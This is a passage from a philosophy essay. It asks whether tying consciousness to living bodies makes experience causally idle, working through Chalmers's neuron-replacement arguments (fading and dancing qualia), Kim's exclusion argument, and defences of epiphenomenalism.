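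An enactivist would also find this account hard to accept, because Tononi and colleagues say that bodies, like rocks, exist only relative to a conscious observer. On their view, a rock that rolls down a hill into an empty car isn't properly the cause of the damage. Legs and lungs wouldn't properly be causes either, which an enactivist can hardly want. She can leave the metaphysics alone and say only that the living woman's words come from one kind of process and the simulated woman's from another. Her view then has the same gap as IIT, because consciousness affects how the agent produces her words but not which words she produces.

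The gap matters for IIT's starting point, which is five features that its supporters find in their own experience by introspection, such as that each experience is a single whole. They say it is immediately and undeniably true that experience has these features, so nobody has to infer them from a report. But an unfolded copy of one of these theorists would list the same five features and defend them just as firmly, although according to IIT it has no unified experience to introspect.

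## Neurons replaced one at a time and whether the physical process does the causing

If an unfolded copy claims to have experiences but has none, nobody is there to be mistaken. It would be much stranger for someone to have experiences and be wrong about nearly all of them. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that anyone who thinks consciousness requires a particular material has to accept that such people are possible.

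Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. Chalmers thinks they depend only on a system's functional organization, described in enough detail to determine everything the system is disposed to do. If he is right, two systems that share that organization have exactly the same kind of experience, whether they are made of neurons or silicon.

### From one neuron to the whole body

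Suppose he is wrong, and a silicon duplicate of the woman in the kitchen would feel nothing. Surgeons could then gradually turn her into that duplicate while she looks at the tomato. First they replace one neuron with a chip. Converters turn the signals it receives into digital form, and turn its output back into the electrical and chemical signals the neuron would have sent, so the neighbouring neurons carry on as before. Next the surgeons replace one of those neighbours. The two chips can communicate digitally, so they don't need converters between them. The surgeons continue until she has no neurons left, and at every stage she moves and speaks as she would have without the surgery.

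The person in Chalmers's example stays connected to a body throughout, so an enactivist might say that the surgeons haven't yet replaced what matters most. The surgeons could then replace her heart with a pump, her muscles with motors, and her glands with devices that send the signals hormones used to carry. At the end she runs on batteries and makes none of her own parts, though she still says at noon that she is hungry. Chalmers says his argument extends to duplicates of a different shape, size and physical makeup, so he could accept these extra steps.

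An autopoietic enactivist has to say that the woman has lost consciousness by the end, either at a single step or gradually.

If her experience vanished at a single step, then replacing one neuron or one gland took her from seeing a vivid kitchen to experiencing nothing. The surgeons could turn her whole experience on and off by swapping that one part. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, because no known fundamental law of nature contains a break of that kind.

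If her experience faded, then halfway through the replacement she would see a dull pink where she used to see bright red, and shades that used to look different would look the same. But she would still say that the tomato is bright red, and she would still pick out the ripest one. She would be sane and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything she experiences. When our own experience fades as we fall asleep, our abilities fade with it. Chalmers concludes that her experience probably doesn't fade, so the duplicate at the end is conscious too.

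The philosopher John Searle imagined that a woman might notice her experience shrinking as chips replace her neurons. She wants to cry out that she is going blind, but she hears her own voice say, "I see a red object." Chalmers replies that nothing in her could produce this horror. Her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done if she had been calm and seeing normally, and Searle would be unlikely to attribute the new thoughts to the chips.

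### Flipping a switch

A second argument is about duplicates whose experiences differ from the original's. Suppose a silicon duplicate would see blue where the woman sees red, and the surgeons divide the replacement into ten equal stages. If red and blue are 60 just-noticeable steps apart (an invented number), at least one stage must change the colour by 6 steps or more, because ten smaller changes couldn't add up to 60. Replacing that tenth of her brain would therefore change the colour by more than enough for her to notice.

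The surgeons install a silicon version of that tenth next to the original, with a switch that selects which one affects the rest of her brain. Each time they flip it, the colour she experiences when looking at the tomato changes, so that it "dances" before her eyes. But her functional profile is the same either way, so she keeps talking about lunch and doesn't mention the change. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading qualia.

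Chalmers admits some loopholes, two of which affect earlier cases. The surgeons can't switch in a circuit that runs far too slowly, so the argument doesn't directly cover a simulated woman if each second of her life takes a day to compute. Chalmers suggests slowing down the original to match. A switch also can't change someone's past, so it can't refute O'Regan's claim that experience depends on laws the perceiver has previously learned.

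Getting from a silicon brain to an ordinary computer takes another change. Chalmers imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people, who gradually take over one another's jobs and keep written records, until one person does everything. He thinks experience would survive if the records preserved the original causal organization. Wiese would probably say that experience is lost here, since the records no longer act on one another directly. But he would again have to say either that experience vanishes at one step or that it fades unnoticed.

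### Whether she would notice

In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) defends the possibility that she wouldn't notice. He doesn't think it absurd that introspection would miss a real change in her experience if the signals reaching the front of her brain are the same. After all, the surgeons chose the chip so that nothing downstream could detect the swap. Similarly, someone who knows a boiler's temperature only from a dial won't notice that an engineer has replaced the sensor with an equally accurate one.

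Some people who have gone blind insist that they can see. Chalmers says that their reasoning is impaired, whereas the woman's works perfectly. Mogensen (2025) reports in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Block disagrees. If her introspection gets her experience completely wrong, then it has, in a natural sense, malfunctioned. Denying this because her functional organization is intact assumes that only functional organization matters.

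This seems a fair reply to Chalmers, but it does not help answer the epiphenomenalism objection, because it allows her experience to change a great deal while her judgements, words and behaviour stay the same.

Chalmers adds that the same thing might then be happening to everyone. Molecules in the brain are always changing, and natural selection favours preserving what they do but not their other properties. If experience depended on those other properties, our experience of the tomato's colour might be changing now. An autopoietic enactivist can resist this better than someone who thinks particular molecules matter, because organisms that stop maintaining themselves die, so natural selection does preserve self-maintenance.

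Mogensen tries to avoid the conclusion that the woman is mistaken about her experience. Suppose an experience is a pattern of activity spread across the brain, and it has to be *brain* activity, much as water has to be H₂O. As the surgeons work, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that the thing in her head is a brain. He compares this with a bronze statue of Aristotle in which admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some point it is unclear whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle, but there is certainly no bronze of anyone else. Likewise, halfway through the operation it is unclear whether the woman still has her original vivid experience, but she certainly has no other. So she never definitely has a faint experience that she calls vivid.

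If the surgeons replace all the neurons that carry visual information first, the patient might lose her sight but keep ordinary hearing and touch, while insisting that she sees a tomato. To rule this out, Mogensen has to assume that no part of the pattern is conscious except as part of the whole. Chalmers accepts a version of this holism, so he cannot easily object. Block favours theories on which a small region of the brain can support a visual experience. But such theories also suggest that experience can occur without being available to introspection, which weakens Chalmers's argument in another way.

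It might also be possible to defend a sudden loss. Sebastián and Martínez, whom Mogensen discusses, suppose that the vividness of experience, *H*, changes over time according to

d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵

where *L* depends on the number of active neurons and can be negative. Vividness is steady when the right-hand side is zero. At *L* = 0 it can stay at 1. As *L* falls to −0.24, the corresponding steady value falls to about 0.77, and at −0.25 it is about 0.71. Below that, the only steady value is 0. Losing one more neuron could therefore cost her all the vividness she has left. Mogensen objects that nobody has given a reason to think vividness obeys this equation, and that it would still pass through every value on its way down, perhaps slowly.

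He prefers a comparison with writing. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again in fainter and fainter pencil, the sentence still describes bright socks until it becomes illegible. Similarly, what carries an experience might decay without making the tomato look any duller.

An autopoietic enactivist can adapt Mogensen's first answer by saying that there is no exact number of replaced organs at which the woman stops being alive. This answers Chalmers but not the epiphenomenalism objection, because the enactivist still accepts that the duplicate at the end could say that it sees red while feeling nothing.

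### A different cause of the same words

An enactivist also needs to explain what experience does in someone who has it. Dempsey and Shani reject dualism to counter one form of epiphenomenalism and use a dynamical systems approach to counter another. They call the result a non-reductive identity theory.

The first form is presumably Huxley's, which they rule out by identifying experience with a bodily process. The second is presumably that experience is physical but acts only through features unrelated to its being experience, as the wedding guests bent the floor only through their weight. A dynamical description could help with the second form. A whirlpool is only moving water, but the shape of the whole flow determines where a leaf in it goes. If experience is a similar pattern in the body, the pattern itself may help determine what the body does next.

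A silicon system might have the same dynamics as a living brain, which is a problem for enactivism. If those dynamics are enough for experience, the silicon system is conscious and the enactivist has accepted functionalism. If experience also requires living tissue, the dynamics don't explain what the tissue adds.

The switch in Chalmers's second argument is a good test of what the identity reply achieves, because both circuits are in the same head. When the neural circuit is in control, it produces the word "red" while the silicon circuit stands by. So if the woman's experience is activity in the neural circuit, her experience produces the word.

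Difference-making is less straightforward. The table assumes that only neurons can support an experience of colour.

| What the surgeons do | How the tomato looks to her | What she says |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Red | It looks red |
| Make the neural circuit respond as it does to green | Green | It looks green |
| Cut the neural circuit and put nothing in its place | No colour | She can't see its colour |
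| Switch to the silicon circuit | No colour | It looks red |

The identity reply succeeds in the second and third rows. As long as her neurons are in control, a change in how the tomato looks comes with a change in what she says, so her words are good evidence that it looks red rather than green. But her functional profile also changes in both rows, and a functionalist can say that this is why her words change. Only the last row changes the material while keeping the profile fixed, and there she says the same thing as before.

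As with the bacterium's flagella, this doesn't mean her experience has no effect while the neural circuit is in control. But nobody could tell from her words which circuit was in control.

### Roles and what fills them

Block's *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025) suggests that consciousness may depend on what physically realizes a functional role as well as on the role itself, which gives an enactivist a useful way to put the reply.

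According to *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog post about Block's article, he distinguishes the brain's computations from the "subcomputational" processes that carry them out. His main candidate for such a process is the mixture of electrical and chemical signalling in most animals' nervous systems. Block answers the objection that these processes are just lower-level computations by arguing that at some level below them there is something that isn't a computation.

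His evidence comes partly from evolution. He describes comb jellies, one of the oldest animal lineages, as having almost purely electrical nervous systems, whereas every animal that seems a plausible candidate for consciousness also uses chemical signals between neurons. But chemical signals may matter only because they make learning easier or help one neuron inhibit another, in which case anything else that did the same might be good enough. As Schilling and Krauss point out, a physical difference between an organism and a simulation doesn't by itself show that consciousness requires biology.

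Realizers clearly have effects, as the thermostat's metal strip does. But Block's candidate for the realizer of experience is mostly inside the skull, so an enactivist who wants to use his distinction has to argue that the realizer of the woman's experience includes her hands and glands.

### Whether a role can cause anything

The distinction also lets the enactivist turn the objection on the functionalist. If the realizer moves the woman's mouth, it isn't obvious what is left for the role to do. The best-known argument of this kind is the exclusion argument of the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Applied to the woman, it goes roughly as follows:

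1. Her experience of red depends on a physical state of her brain and body but isn't identical with it.
2. If a physical event has a sufficient cause, it has a sufficient physical cause. Her physical state is therefore enough to make her say "red".
3. Her saying "red" doesn't have two separate sufficient causes.
4. So her experience doesn't cause her to say it.

Strøm-Hansen (2021), in *Epiphenomenalism and Knowledge*, uses similar premises to argue for epiphenomenalism. He allows that some events have two sufficient causes, as when a swimmer in the rain is wet from both the sea and the rain. But it would be odd if everything we did had two sufficient causes. Even then, experience would not change what we did, because the physical cause would have been enough without it.

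Block had raised a related worry in 1990. A pill is dormitive if it has some property that causes sleep. The pill's chemistry puts the patient to sleep, and its being dormitive doesn't also cause the sleep. Similarly, if being in pain is having some state that causes wincing, that state causes the wince, and the fact that someone has such a state seems to add nothing. The worry is strongest for effects that are part of the definition, such as sleep or wincing. A pill's being dormitive may well have other effects, such as causing a careful parent to put it on a high shelf.

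A functionalist has at least two answers. She can say that pain is whichever state fills the role in a given creature, and so has that state's effects. But then the woman and her silicon duplicate have different states, and the functionalist has to explain what makes both of them conscious. Or she can deny that role and realizer compete as causes, just as being red doesn't compete with being scarlet when the pigeon pecks. This answer fits the view that causes are difference-makers, because what the woman says changes if the role changes but not if only the realizer does.

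The functionalist can more easily show that experience makes a difference than that it produces anything, while the reverse is true for an enactivist who identifies experience with a bodily process. Even if the exclusion argument succeeds, it gives the functionalist a different problem without solving the enactivist's. The functionalist's problem also gives us less reason to doubt our reports of experience, because her view rules out unconscious duplicates who would make the same reports.

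Autopoietic enactivists may face the exclusion argument too. If different materials could realize a self-maintaining organization, as Gonçalves thinks, then being self-maintaining looks a lot like a role. The exclusion argument would then imply that the molecules do all the causing. But Kim himself thought that a whole can have effects its parts don't have. For example, a table that weighs ten kilograms can tip a scale that none of its molecules could tip. An enactivist can say the same about one particular body, with its own weight and chemistry, but less easily about a property that this body shares with bodies of quite different kinds.

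### Which biological claim causes the trouble

Not everyone who ties consciousness to life faces this problem. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel distinguishes two kinds of biological naturalism. On the first, consciousness requires some broad ability or cognitive mechanism that familiar kinds of computers can't have. On the second, a computer could match a conscious animal in those respects and still feel nothing, because it would lack some necessary low-level process. He thinks Godfrey-Smith can be read as holding the first view and Searle the second, while Block explores both.

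The first kind avoids epiphenomenalism, because it implies that no computer could be a functional duplicate of a conscious animal. But its defenders have to show that consciousness requires some ability that computers can't have. If frogs are conscious, it would have to be true that computers will never be able to match a frog. Schwitzgebel doesn't rule this out, but he notes that most of the leading scientific candidates for what consciousness requires, such as monitoring one's own states, look like things a computer could do.

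The second kind is directly open to the objection. Schwitzgebel complains that it "de-psychologizes" consciousness, which we might have expected to do something important in our mental lives. He also thinks intelligent aliens have probably evolved from many different materials, and that it would be suspicious if only those made like us were conscious. His point about aliens isn't much of a problem for autopoietic enactivists, because aliens that evolved presumably maintain themselves too.

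Saad (2024), in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, looks for the biological claim that matters most to whether AI systems could be conscious. He rejects as the crux the claim that every experience is identical with a biological state, because weaker claims would also exclude AI systems. One such claim is that an experience depends partly on a biological state and partly on something else, such as readiness to move in certain ways. Another is that it depends on a functional role that, given the laws of nature, only living tissue can fill. All these views imply what he calls the biological requirement, that given the laws of nature, anything with an experience must have some biological state. He doesn't argue that the requirement is true.

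The epiphenomenalism objection depends on whether a duplicate that lacks only the required biological state could fill the same functional role as a conscious being. If it could, the objection applies in full. If only living tissue can fill the role, there can't be an unconscious duplicate, and experience can have all the effects of the role. The biological requirement is true in both cases, so an enactivist can deny that machines will ever be conscious without implying that consciousness has no effects, as long as she also denies that machines could ever fill that role.

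Kleiner suggests a more radical definition, on which biological naturalism is true if no single formal description captures what conscious organisms have in common. He thinks this would exclude artificial systems, to the extent that engineers need a formal description of what they build. But the definition would also make it very hard to say what difference consciousness makes, because nobody could specify what a conscious organism has that its duplicate lacks.

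### Accepting that experience has no effects

The remaining option is to accept the objection's conclusion. Strøm-Hansen does so because he thinks felt qualities aren't physical. He relies partly on Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a colourless room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like, which she hadn't known from the physical facts. Jackson has since become a physicalist.

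Chalmers's replacement arguments don't rule out the possibility that experience is a mere effect of physical processes. Even if the arguments succeed, they show only that, under the laws of nature, functional duplicates have the same experiences. Chalmers notes that this is compatible with some views on which experience isn't physical, and such a view could still deny that experience causes anything.

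Epiphenomenalism seems to imply that the woman's report of how the tomato looks can't express knowledge, but William Robinson denies this. He argues that the same event in her brain causes both the experience and the report, so she wouldn't normally make the report without having the experience. If one switch turns on both a hall lamp and a cellar lamp, someone who sees the hall lamp come on can know that the cellar is lit, although neither lamp affects the other.

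Dwayne Moore objects that two effects of one cause can be irrelevant to each other. In his example, a twig hits a rock in a stream and knocks off two grains of sand. One stops at the bank, and the other floats a kilometre down a different branch. Strøm-Hansen replies that no law connects where the two grains end up, whereas Robinson thinks a law connects the brain event with the experience. Moore also points out that under a different law, the same brain event could have caused an itch. Strøm-Hansen answers that a clock can be reliable even though it could have been broken.

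These are good replies, but Strøm-Hansen assumes that the brain event is necessary for the report. In the objection's central case it isn't, because the duplicate makes the same report without it. It is as if the hall lamp had a second switch that isn't connected to the cellar. Suppose nine speakers in ten are living and conscious, the tenth is an unconscious duplicate, and all ten say that the tomato looks red. Someone who hears one of them speak should be 90 percent confident that the speaker is conscious, just as she was before. Robinson's defence can explain how a report helps us tell red from green, but not how it helps us tell a conscious speaker from an unconscious duplicate. The defence may work well for now, since nobody has built such a duplicate, but it would become less reliable if somebody did.

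Chalmers has suggested that we know our experience by direct acquaintance, so it need not cause our beliefs. If so, the woman has evidence her duplicate doesn't have. But acquaintance doesn't cause her to say she is acquainted with her experience, and her duplicate will say the same just as sincerely.

An epiphenomenalist can say that experience evolved as a by-product of something useful. Jackson compared it to the weight of a polar bear's coat, which comes with the warmth.

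That could explain why there is experience at all, but not why it fits our needs so well. As William James pointed out in 1890, harmful things mostly hurt and useful things mostly feel good. If feelings had no effects, a burn could have felt delightful and we would have pulled our hands away just as fast. An epiphenomenalist has to say that the laws connecting bodies with feelings happen to produce this match. An autopoietic enactivist can offer a better explanation, that the pain of a burn is part of how a living body protects itself, but only if the pain itself helps protect the body.
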